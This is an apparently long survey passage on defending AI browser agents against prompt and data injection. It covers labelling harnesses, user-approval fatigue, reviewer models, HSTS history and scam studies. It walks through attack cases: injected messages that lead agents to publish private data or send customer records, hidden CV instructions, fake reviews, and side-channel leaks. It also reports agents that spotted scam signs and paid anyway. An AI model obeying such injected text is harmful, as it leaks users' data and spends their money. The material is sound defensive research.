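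Labels on individual elements also help prevent leaks within a single site, which a barrier between origins cannot detect. In one test, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs, while SPIDES stopped it every time. The permitted-flow policy would let the agent type the address into the profile, because both are on the same site. But publishing it requires a click on "Save changes", which the harness blocks once the hostile message has entered the agent's context.

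That protection depends on SPIDES's assumption that filling in a form has no consequences until someone submits it. Many online editors save text as the user types, so on those sites the address could become public before the agent clicked anything.

### The test on MicroNet

To compare the defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed imitation of the web with 28 linked sites and 470 pages. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled the elements themselves. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which move data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks try to cause an unauthorised action and half try to leak data. The attacker may own a site, post on a trusted site, or control a frame on a trusted site, such as an advertisement.

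The researchers wanted a result that did not depend on how well a model resists injection, so for the 50 attacks that used instructions, they assumed that the injection always worked. Whenever the attacker's text reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's sequence of actions. The other six attacks supplied false data. For those, the researchers used the models' real responses, because nobody could specify in advance what a deceived model would do.

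They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The ranges below run from the lowest model average to the highest:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% to 96% | 58% to 91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58% to 93% |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% | 43% to 68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

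UCM's low attack success rate would have been much higher on a benchmark with more false data. UCM stopped all 50 attacks that used instructions, but between 43% and 63% of the six that used false data succeeded. SPIDES stopped these six as well, because a value that the agent inspects keeps its untrusted label, so the next consequential action needs approval. Six attacks are too few to show how well SPIDES would handle a wide variety of false data.

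SPIDES completed more tasks than UCM with every model. With Claude Opus 5.5, it also outperformed the undefended agent, by 67% to 58%. The provider's safety filters had blocked some requests that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES often hid that material from the main model. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42. It also required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, while UCM required none.

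### When a label is wrong

Biba's report warned that its strict policy protects data only as far as people have assigned integrity levels properly. An agent's harness has the same limit. It applies labels exactly as assigned, so if a hostile comment is labeled "trusted", the planner reads it and may act on it without any check.

The simplest mistake is to forget a label. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted and public if neither it nor anything around it has a label. An operator who adds a comment section and forgets to label it therefore exposes the agent to every commenter. Narisetty and colleagues point out the same weakness in FIDES as deployed, and they consider label assignment under-specified in every system they reviewed.

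Seip and colleagues reverse the default in SA-CUA, a system that operates a computer through its screen. It hides everything except the areas that a rule identifies as trusted. A missing rule therefore makes the agent less useful but does not expose it to an attacker. A language model writes the rules from a page's structure, with the text removed, so a hostile comment cannot influence its own label. A later check reads the text, but it can only change an area's label from trusted to untrusted.

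The difference matters most when a site's operator has not supplied labels. UCM has an automatic method for such sites, and Nikolić and colleagues report that it agrees closely with human labels on Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab. But when Seip and colleagues tested it with the model Qwen3.8-27B, it left 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible to the agent, while their own method left none. They tested a competing method with only one model, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Even a much smaller share would be a serious problem, because an attacker needs only one visible comment.

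An agent can be useful even when everything is hidden by default. With the same model, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues adapted to computer screens. One reason is that when an untrusted value matches an expectation the system formed from trusted sources alone, SA-CUA can accept it without asking the user.

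People can also disagree about what counts as trusted. One AgentDojo banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions but treated the amounts and dates as trusted. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without breaking any policy. Yet someone who sends the user money chooses the amount. Under Seip and colleagues' definition, data is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to change, so the amount would be untrusted. Their definition is easy to apply consistently, but it covers harmless details such as the time of a post.

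Labels that list who may read a piece of data can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the recipients may have shared it more widely. SPIDES lists whole websites as readers, so its labels don't distinguish a private message to a friend from a public post on the same site.

### Honest operators and an ideal approver

UCM and SPIDES both assume that the operators of trusted sites are honest. Nikolić and colleagues argue that this is a modest assumption, since half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations that would lose a lot by attacking their own visitors. But even a law-abiding operator can have interests that differ from the user's. A shop would like the agent to choose the more expensive earbuds, and everything the shop writes about them reaches the agent as trusted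 text.

The user's list of trusted sites can also contain mistakes. If the user adds a malicious site, its operator can label an attack as trusted. If the user leaves out a site where they have an account, SPIDES treats their private data there as public and applies the weaker rule to clicks. Separately, an attacker who gets a script into a trusted page through cross-site scripting can use it to change the labels.

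The zero in the MicroNet results also depends on a perfect approver. In runs without an attack, the researchers approved every request. In runs with one, they refused any request that the attacker had influenced, using another language model to judge this for the false-data attacks. A real user doesn't know which requests an attacker has influenced. The user who wanted earbuds with a good review sees the same purchase request whether the review is genuine or not.

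SPIDES is therefore a structural fix only for the attacks it stops without consulting anyone. An operator could extend this to the other attacks by having the harness refuse every action that fails a check, but the agent would then fail at the tasks for which it now needs approval. Whether anyone can use such a system outside a test may also depend on who would write and maintain the labels.

### Secrets revealed by which steps run

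Even with correct labels, an agent can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. Denning illustrated this with a single line of code:

```
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Suppose a program has a secret variable a and a public variable b, which starts at 1. If a is 0, the program sets b to 0. Otherwise b stays at 1. Anyone who reads b afterwards knows whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copying a value.

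An agent can also leak information through whether it takes an action. Suppose a user writes, "Read the message from the board, and if they have approved the merger, look up flights to Oslo." The search contains only the name of a city, but someone who knows about the request and can read the travel site's records can learn the board's decision from whether a search took place. This is a side channel, in which information leaks through a system's observable behaviour instead of its messages.

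A harness can catch some of these leaks by labelling decisions as well as data. Denning described a machine, designed by J. S. Fenton, that did this for ordinary programs. When a step depended on a secret condition, the machine treated the step itself as secret and blocked it from writing to anything public. The context label in FIDES works similarly, because anything the planner writes after inspecting a secret is labelled with that secret's permitted readers. However, under the rule that satisfying either policy is enough, the Oslo search would still go ahead if the board's message was trusted.

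Costa and colleagues prove only that their method can block explicit flows. They accept that an attacker who observes the agent's tool calls may learn something from which calls it makes and in what order. A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would require everything the attacker can observe to be the same whatever the secret is. They reject it as too restrictive, because after reading a secret the agent could do almost nothing that the attacker could observe.

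CaMeL's developers found such leaks in their own system. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers demonstrated two, one through an indirect dependence on private data and one through errors that the attacker triggers. If an error occurs only when a secret has a certain value, it can reveal that value by stopping the program before its later steps run. The developers also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

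Each yes-or-no step reveals at most one bit, so this is a slow way to steal a document. Short secrets are more exposed. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, and 20 such steps can distinguish slightly more than that (2²⁰). An attacker would still need a plan whose steps depend on the code in the right way, which is hard to arrange if the planner never reads the attacker's text. For a particularly sensitive decision, the user can remove the dependence by asking the agent to look up the flights either way.

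## Warnings that cannot be dismissed, and approval requests from agents

SOPGuard, SPIDES and several other designs ask the user to approve any action that fails a check, so their protection depends on how well users answer. Similarly, when a browser could not confirm that its connection to a website was secure, it used to show a warning and let the user decide whether to continue. Browser makers eventually removed that choice for many sites.

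### What a certificate warning asks

When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, the site's server presents a certificate. A certificate authority, an organisation the browser trusts, uses the certificate to vouch that a particular public key belongs to the site's domain name. The browser checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the name matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.

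Suppose a user opens a bank's website over a café's wireless network that an attacker controls. The attacker can intercept the connection and pose as the bank but cannot present a valid certificate for the bank's domain, so the browser shows a warning. If the user continues anyway, the attacker can steal the session cookie and use the account.

The browser could refuse to connect, but many of these warnings are false alarms. A misconfigured server or a wireless network's login page can cause the same warning as an attack. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites an estimate that a fifth of the thousand most popular HTTPS sites triggered a false warning.

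### How often people clicked through

Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in May and June 2013, using data from users who had agreed to share it. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most of the people who saw them, a better result than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, but part of the gap between its click-through rate and Firefox's arose because Firefox by default remembered a decision to continue to a site, while Chrome showed the warning every time. A user who turned back from one faulty site and continued to a second one nine times would have clicked through one warning out of two in Firefox,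 but nine out of ten in Chrome.

Users also showed signs of fatigue. In Chrome, they clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the common warning faster, typically in about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 for expired certificates. But expired certificates may surprise people more, because the site worked before. Requiring extra clicks had little effect. Firefox required three clicks to continue, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third.

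Google then redesigned Chrome's warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The new design replaced a technical paragraph about certificates with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, and the option to continue became a plain link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". After Google released this design in Chrome 37, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

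The researchers had also hoped that people would understand the new warning, but comprehension remained low in their surveys. The design helped mainly by steering people towards the safe choice. Users still continued past 38% of the warnings, and some of the reasoning behind such decisions is backwards. In an earlier study that Felt and colleagues cite, several people thought they could ignore a certificate warning on a bank's website because banks have good security.

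### Removing the option to continue

HTTP Strict Transport Security, or HSTS, takes the decision away from users at sites that ask for it. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, specify how it works:

1. A user visits the bank over HTTPS, and the certificate is valid. The server's reply includes the line `Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000`, which tells the browser to insist on secure connections to this site for 31,536,000 seconds, or one year.
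2. The browser stores the site's name and the date when the instruction expires.
3. If the user later follows an old link that begins with "http", the browser changes it to "https" before it contacts the site.
4. If the browser finds anything wrong with the certificate, it ends the connection. The error page has no option to continue.

The browser accepts the instruction only over a connection without errors. Otherwise an attacker on the network could send a max-age of zero, which cancels the protection.

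HSTS makes false alarms the site's responsibility. A bank that lets its certificate expire locks out its own customers, so it has a strong reason to renew in time. The browser no longer has to distinguish attacks from mistakes, because the bank has agreed in advance that either should stop the connection.

HSTS meets all three parts of the test for a structural fix against an attacker on the network, as long as the computer's list of trusted authorities is sound. The browser makes the decision, it relies on a certificate that the attacker cannot forge, and the user cannot click through the warning. Hodges and colleagues note that an attacker can get around HSTS by persuading the user to install a false certificate authority, but that takes considerably more persuasion than getting them to click "continue". HSTS also does not stop phishing, because a look-alike site can have a valid certificate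 for its own domain.

### The first visit

HSTS also does nothing until the browser has received the site's instruction. If a user types the bank's address into a new laptop, the browser may try an unencrypted connection first, and an attacker on the network can answer it without presenting a certificate.

Preload lists close this gap for the sites on them. Browser makers include a list of HSTS sites with the browser, so the rule applies from the first visit. Mozilla (2012) introduced one in a test version of Firefox, and all the major browsers now have them. Chrome's built-in rules for sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter already had a large effect in 2013, when Akhawe and Felt found that users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

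Chrome has since narrowed the gap for sites not on the list. In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission, by default, before it makes an insecure connection to a public website. Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks only if that fails.

This would have been intolerable when most of the web was unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of Chrome's page loads in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Chrome also does not repeatedly warn users about insecure sites they visit regularly. In a trial, the median user got less than one warning a week, and 95% of users got fewer than three.

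The new warning still has a "Continue to site" button, so an attacker who blocks the HTTPS connection needs the user to click it, which is easier than getting past a browser that refuses to continue. Users may pay more attention to a warning they rarely see, but Thompson and colleagues do not report how many people in the trial continued.

### Agents that ask before acting

Many agents ask for permission before taking consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub's Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

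Agents' approval requests can be much more frequent than browser warnings. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals a browser agent would need if it asked before every consequential action, including clicks. To comment on or upvote one post on an imitation of Reddit or GitLab, the agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals on average, depending on the site and the model. One small task could therefore interrupt the user more often than Chrome's new warning interrupts the median user in a week.

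Almost all of an agent's requests are legitimate, because the agent is usually doing what the user asked. A user who approves 50 harmless requests a day will approve more than 18,000 in a year, possibly without seeing a malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people start to approve requests without considering them. The 2013 browser data suggests this worry is realistic, although click-through rates for certificate errors may not carry over to something as different as a request to send an email. An attacker may also be able to influence the wording of a request so that a harmful action looks routine.

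If people approve too readily, designers can try to ask them less often. They can make the action harmless, let another model decide, or find a rule that settles most cases.

### Sandboxes

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. Without a sandbox, the harness has to ask the user to approve each command, because a command might delete the user's files or send passwords to a stranger. In a sandbox, the agent works on a copy of the project, and the operating system blocks its access to the network and the rest of the disk. The agent can run, rewrite or delete anything in the copy without asking, and the user decides once, at the end, whether to accept the changes.

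A boundary enforced by the operating system can be a structural fix for the harm it contains. The operating system blocks access to the password file even if an injected instruction leads the model to try to open it. The user cannot approve the access by mistake either, unless the harness offers to lift the restriction.

A sandbox is much less useful when an action is meant to affect the outside world, since an email that never leaves the sandbox serves no purpose. Even in coding, a sandbox only postpones some of the risk. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that reads an instruction to install a malicious software package that looks relevant to the task. In a sandbox, the package cannot reach the user's files during the repair. If the user accepts the finished work, however, the package becomes part of the project and will run wherever the project runs. Deciding whether to accept the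 work is also harder than answering the approval requests it replaced, because the decision may depend on hundreds of changed lines instead of a single command.

### A second model as reviewer

Chrome's built-in agent uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to review actions before they take effect. Parker describes the process:

1. The planning model reads the web page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the shopping basket.
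2. The Critic receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but not the unfiltered content of the page.
3. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal, and either approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

An injection on the page cannot reach the Critic directly. Xiang and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation for any model that makes security decisions. They accept that an attacker can manipulate a reviewing model as well as the agent it reviews, but they think some decisions are too complicated for fixed rules. The reviewer should therefore see only structured information and answer only a narrow question. Developers would then have to make it reliable at one small job, which is easier than making it resist manipulation by any possible text.

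The Critic is still not a structural fix, because it replaces the user's judgment with a model's. It has to judge whether an action serves the user's goal, and an attacker can choose a harmful action that appears to. The planning model has read the attacker's text and may propose that action. The Critic also has less information because the page is hidden from it. If the user wants well-reviewed earbuds, the Critic can confirm that buying earbuds fits the request, but it cannot tell whether the reviews are genuine. A similar reviewing model missed most of the false-data attacks in the test by Choi and colleagues.

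A reviewing model that fails the test does not get tired, and it may well still outperform a user who has stopped reading. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, withstood every injection attempt in the testing that Anthropic commissioned. But attackers can practice attacks on a reviewing model just as they can on an agent.

Even with the Critic, Chrome's agent stops for the user's approval before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email, according to Berschadski. The Critic may prevent some bad requests from reaching the user, but the user still decides on the most important actions.

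### Asking only when a rule cannot decide

A harness that tracks labels can settle many cases without anyone's judgment. To defend against injection, it needs to request the user's approval for a payment only when untrusted text, such as an email, has influenced that payment. Approval of other payments might still catch the model's own mistakes.

Kolluri and colleagues wanted to measure how much work this saves the user. Earlier studies had counted the tasks an agent could complete when the harness blocked every action that failed a check. They had then compared the result with an undefended agent that could do anything, although in practice such an agent would often have to ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues therefore proposed two measures. If v is the number of tool calls in a task that fail the check and need approval, then

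approval load = the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes two without asking for approval, completes one after three approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 3. TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are all 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%.

The approval load leaves out failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the check, and Kolluri and colleagues argue that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. The user would still have to answer some requests before then, so the measure understates the total number of requests.

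Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is a version of FIDES whose planner takes the policies into account. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, running each five times:

| Agent | Approval load with o4-mini | Approval load with GPT-5 | Completed without approvals (GPT-5) | Completed with any number of approvals (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.6 | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
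| Asks only when a label check fails | 34.6 | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 36.8 | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 19.2 | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The first two agents plan in the same way and complete the same share of tasks, so the difference in how many approvals they need is the number that the rule saves. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, which is the improvement the paper emphasises. That is roughly one approval for every four completed tasks instead of one for every two. With GPT-5, it needed 5.7 times fewer. But with the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any approvals. The method seems to need a model that can reason well about the rules.

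TCR@0 also indicates how many tasks an agent would complete if its harness copied HSTS and offered no way to approve a blocked action. With GPT-5, FIDES would lose about 22 percentage points of task completion and PRUDENTIA about 7. Allowing PRUDENTIA one approval per task would recover nearly all of its loss, since its TCR@1 was 79.5%. The loss would probably be larger in real work, because few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan.

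On the imitations of Reddit and GitLab, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and none of the attacks succeeded. The agent could upvote a post or comment on it without reading any untrusted text, so the user had nothing to decide.

These measures count questions and do not assess the answers. For the AgentDojo runs in the table, which contained no attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve every request. For attacks, they assumed that the user would refuse the harmful requests. Asking fewer questions may make the second assumption more realistic, but the researchers did not test it with people.

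### One endorsement or ten approvals

PRUDENTIA avoids some approval requests, each of which would permit one action, by prompting the user for an endorsement instead. An endorsement is a decision by a trusted party, here the user, to treat a piece of untrusted content as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. The email is harmless, but its label is "untrusted". PRUDENTIA can handle it in two ways:

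- **Approval:** The agent reads the email, which makes its context untrusted. Every one of the ten actions then fails the check, and the user has to approve them one at a time.
- **Endorsement:** The agent asks the user to endorse the email before reading it. If the user agrees, the harness changes the email's label to "trusted", and the agent carries out all ten actions without asking again.

Endorsement is wasteful if no consequential action follows. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. PRUDENTIA planned only to read the appointment descriptions and the email and report back, so it completed the task without asking the user to endorse anything.

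The model chooses between the two, but it cannot avoid the question altogether. If it reads the email without an endorsement, then regardless of any injected instruction, its context becomes untrusted and the harness will request approval for every later action that fails the check.

### The cost of a mistaken endorsement

Suppose an attacker has written the seventh item on the list, which tells the agent to send the company's customer records to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user sees a request to send those records and can refuse it while allowing the other nine. With an endorsement, the user has to notice the instruction while reading the email. If the user misses it, the harness treats it as though the user had written it.

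A mistaken approval lets through one bad action, but a mistaken endorsement can let through any number. Suppose an attack requires three harmful actions, and the user overlooks a harmful request 40% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the user would approve all three actions in 6.4% of cases (0.4³). If the user were equally likely to overlook the attack when endorsing the email, it would succeed in 40% of cases. The real gap is probably smaller, because a user who has stopped reading may approve all three requests, and a user who endorses one email instead of approving ten actions might have enough attention to examine it properly.

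Endorsement can also expose private data. Kolluri and colleagues gave users no general way to mark secret data as public, because whether it is safe to release depends on the situation. But their policies allow the agent to send data to anyone if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Once the user has endorsed the email, its instructions no longer count as untrusted, so the harness would let the agent send the customer records.

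In this respect an endorsement resembles the old "Enable Content" button, which made a whole file trusted after one click. PRUDENTIA's request is better because the harness can show the user where the email came from, using labels the sender cannot alter. Kolluri and colleagues recommend this but leave the design of the request to future work. The harness would also need to show exactly the text the model will read, since an email can contain text invisible on the screen.

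A harness could limit the damage by asking once about ten specific actions instead of about the email. The agent would read the list, propose all ten tool calls and wait. The harness would show them together, let the user strike out any of them, and then allow only the rest. The user would still answer a single request, and approving a harmful item by mistake would not authorise anything beyond that item. This works only if the agent can specify all ten actions in advance. If the fourth depends on the result of the third, the harness has to ask again.

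## Where no structural fix can exist

A user can remove a harmful action from a list only if they recognise it as harmful. Suppose an agent proposes to buy headphones because of their excellent reviews, but the seller wrote the reviews. The user reads the same reviews and has no more reason than the agent to refuse. A structural fix would replace this judgment with a check on some fact, but there may be no fact to check when the question is whether praise is honest.

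### The argument step by step

In a data-dependent task, choosing the right action requires reading untrusted or private content. Zverev and colleagues included such tasks in their test of SPIDES, which handles them by asking the user for approval. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that existing defences neglect a similar group of tasks and proposes a benchmark with five of them.

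The argument that no structural fix can fully protect a task that depends on untrusted content has four steps:

1. A structural fix decides on a fact that software can check and the attacker cannot forge, such as the origin of a web page.
2. Some tasks consist of judging content. A user who asks for well-reviewed headphones wants the agent to buy one pair if its reviews are good and a different pair if they are bad.
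3. The agent's action therefore has to change with the reviews. An agent that bought the same pair whatever the reviews contained would not be doing the task.
4. Whoever writes the reviews can therefore influence the purchase. A dishonest seller only has to write what satisfied customers would have written.

The last step can be made more precise. Let t be the text that the agent reads, and let c be everything about the text that software can check, such as which account posted it and when. The agent's action is then some function f(t, c). If the customers of a good product and the dishonest seller of a bad one produce the same t and the same c, then

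action for the good product = f(t, c) = action for the bad product

The agent buys both products or neither, because nothing in the input distinguishes them. The same is true if a person or a fixed rule makes the decision, and greater intelligence does not help. Unlike the inseparability theorem, this argument would apply even to a model that never obeyed an injected instruction.

Lies can still fail. Many liars are careless, and a good judge may notice that forty reviews appeared on the same day or that they praise a feature the headphones lack. The list of checkable facts can also grow. Users had to judge whether a login page belonged to their bank until passkeys replaced that judgment with a comparison of addresses. If a shop accepts reviews only from people who bought the product, its sales records become part of c, and a seller needs real orders to post fake praise.

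The attacker can also choose only among the actions that the harness allows. If A is the set of those actions, the most that an attacker can cost the user is

worst loss = the largest loss(a) for any action a in A

A structural fix cannot establish that the reviews are honest, but it can remove the most expensive actions from A.

### Buying headphones on the strength of reviews

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed wireless headphones from a particular shop for no more than $150. The designs in earlier sections can guarantee several things about this purchase:

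| What the user wants | What design can do |
|---|---|
| The order goes to the right shop | The harness compares the checkout page's origin with the shop's |
| The total stays within $150 | The user signs a payment mandate with that limit, and the payment companies refuse anything above it |
| The parcel goes to the user's home | The harness supplies the address and blocks an order that has a different one |
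| The card number stays secret | A credential broker pays without showing the number to the model |
| The reviews are honest | No guarantee |
| The headphones are a good choice | No guarantee |

If a review contains an instruction to send five pairs of headphones to a stranger, the address check blocks the order. But fake praise passes every check, and the user can lose up to $150 and have to spend time returning the headphones.

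Fake praise is a form of data injection. The attacker supplies false or slanted data that contains no instruction, and an agent doing its task properly makes the choice the attacker wants. Choi and colleagues use "data injection" more narrowly, for text that a model mistakes for another part of its context, such as a sender's name. A harness can prevent some of those attacks by taking the sender's name from the mail server and keeping it separate from the text. That separation does not stop a fake review, because the review is already where reviews belong.

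Reading more carefully may not help either. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake reviews written by a language model from real ones. Its introduction warns that these models could make such reviews trivial to produce on an industrial scale.

### What a seller's claim is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much a seller's own words can influence an agent's choice. The researchers showed models two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence of marketing to one pair. They then raised the price of that pair until the model chose it only half the time. If that happens when the pair costs 13% more, the sentence is worth 13% of the price to the seller.

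| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Estimates for this claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs tested, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also old models now. The differences between models are more informative, since the same sentence could be worth ten times as much to a seller facing one model as to one facing another.

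The researchers treated every claim as true, so the experiment measured influence, not deception. A model has some reason to prefer headphones that experts recommend. But a dishonest seller can falsely claim the same recommendation in the same words, giving the model identical input. Making the model ignore all such claims would protect the user from the lie but also deprive them of useful information.

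*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in a more realistic web shop. The agents' choices shifted predictably and substantially when the researchers varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges. A shopper would want ratings to influence the agent's choice, but a seller can predict the effect of changing them.

### Orders delegated to a document

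A user who tells an agent to "do what this email asks" wants it to follow instructions in the email, so those instructions are not necessarily an attack. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give a milder example. A user asks for a summary of a GitLab issue, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Untrusted text has changed the agent's task, but the user is probably glad of it. In their view, this differs from a harmful injection in where the text came from and how much it changed the task.

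A harness can check part of each. It may be able to confirm from the mail server's records that an email came from a colleague's account, but not that the colleague still controls the account or wrote the request without being deceived. The user or the harness can also limit what the agent can do in response to the email. Narisetty and colleagues describe an agent that reads an email and, if it contains a meeting request, adds the meeting to the user's calendar. For this task, the harness could allow only tool calls that create an event in the user's own calendar and send nothing to anyone. A stranger could still add a false meeting, but the user could delete it.

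"Pay the bill in this email" has the same form, but a mistake could cost thousands of dollars. Narisetty and colleagues write that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks designers can secure, and they call this the deepest open problem in the area. In practice, a designer can start with the formula for the worst loss by assuming that the attacker wrote the document, listing the actions it could still cause, and deciding whether the user could tolerate the worst of them.

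*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper that recommends enforcing security outside the model, acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted. Delegation makes it harder to get the policy right, because the user may not have read the email an agent is handling and so may have no clear wishes about its contents. The owner of a web page at least decides which outside scripts it loads, but people often give agents vague instructions and expect them to work out the details from whatever they find.

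### Summaries that mislead the user

Some attacks cause harm through text alone. If a user asks an agent to explain a contract, the harness has no consequential action to block, yet a misleading answer may lead the user to sign. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions can't stop such attacks, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded them from their goals. This problem will matter more as people act on more agent-written text.

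A summary can mislead by misreporting a document or by accurately reporting a false one. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's software could require the model to support each point in its assessment with a quotation, then check that the quotation appears in the visible part of the CV. This deterministic check would catch an invented qualification, but not a quotation taken out of context or an assessment that left out something important.

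A candidate who lies about having a degree would pass the check, because the CV does list the degree. To catch the lie, the recruiter would have to ask the university. That replaces a judgment about the text with a fact from a source the candidate does not control, which is possible for a degree but much harder for a claim such as "excellent team leader".

### Negotiation and fraud

In a negotiation, the other side normally tries to influence the agent. A harness can enforce a maximum price but cannot ensure a good deal below it. A model given the maximum may reveal it, so the harness could withhold the maximum from the model and refuse offers above it. A patient seller could still estimate the limit by making a series of offers and seeing which ones the agent can't accept.

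There is little experimental evidence on negotiation. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of simulated bargaining in which selling agents obtained higher prices when instructed to anchor, or open with a figure that pulls later offers towards it.

The evidence on fraud is much better. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes, mostly from sites that victims or authorities had reported. They gave agents ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental. Each scam site was designed to show a sign of the fraud before the agent could pay or hand over any data. They also included 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

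The scams succeeded in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the six models were their developers' smaller and cheaper ones, so these rates may not apply to the best models. The researchers did not test people on the same sites, so the results don't show whether agents are easier to defraud than people.

The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that sought a payment, but only 2% of those that sought passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A credential broker could have protected many of those secrets anyway. The agents' judgment was weakest on payment scams, where structural fixes help least.

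In 45% of the runs where the scam succeeded, the agent had identified a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site required 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble withdrawal, and then paid. Agents that raised a concern and continued usually cited the user's request to justify it, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. When the researchers asked directly whether each site was legitimate, the models recognised 97% of the scams. This suggests that many of the failures came from how the agents interpreted their task, although the direct question may also have prompted them to look for signs they had missed.

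### Bank transfers that the victim authorises

In what British banks call authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to send them money. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the victim logs in to the real bank and the bank makes exactly the payment its customer requested.

One defence is Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. If a criminal changes the account number on a builder's invoice to their own, the builder's name will not match the account and the customer gets a warning. The comparison is deterministic, but the customer can usually pay despite the warning. The service does not help a customer who means to pay a fraudulent investment company, because the company's name matches its own account.

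The British figures for 2025 show a similar division. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* reports that losses to invoice fraud, impersonation, and fake orders from a company's chief executive fell to their lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Losses to purchase, investment and romance scams, in which the victim often does intend to pay the recipient, reached their highest over the same period. This is the pattern one would expect if name checks worked, but the totals do not isolate their effect. UK Finance, which represents the banks, credits the falls to the industry's investment in prevention and to customer education.

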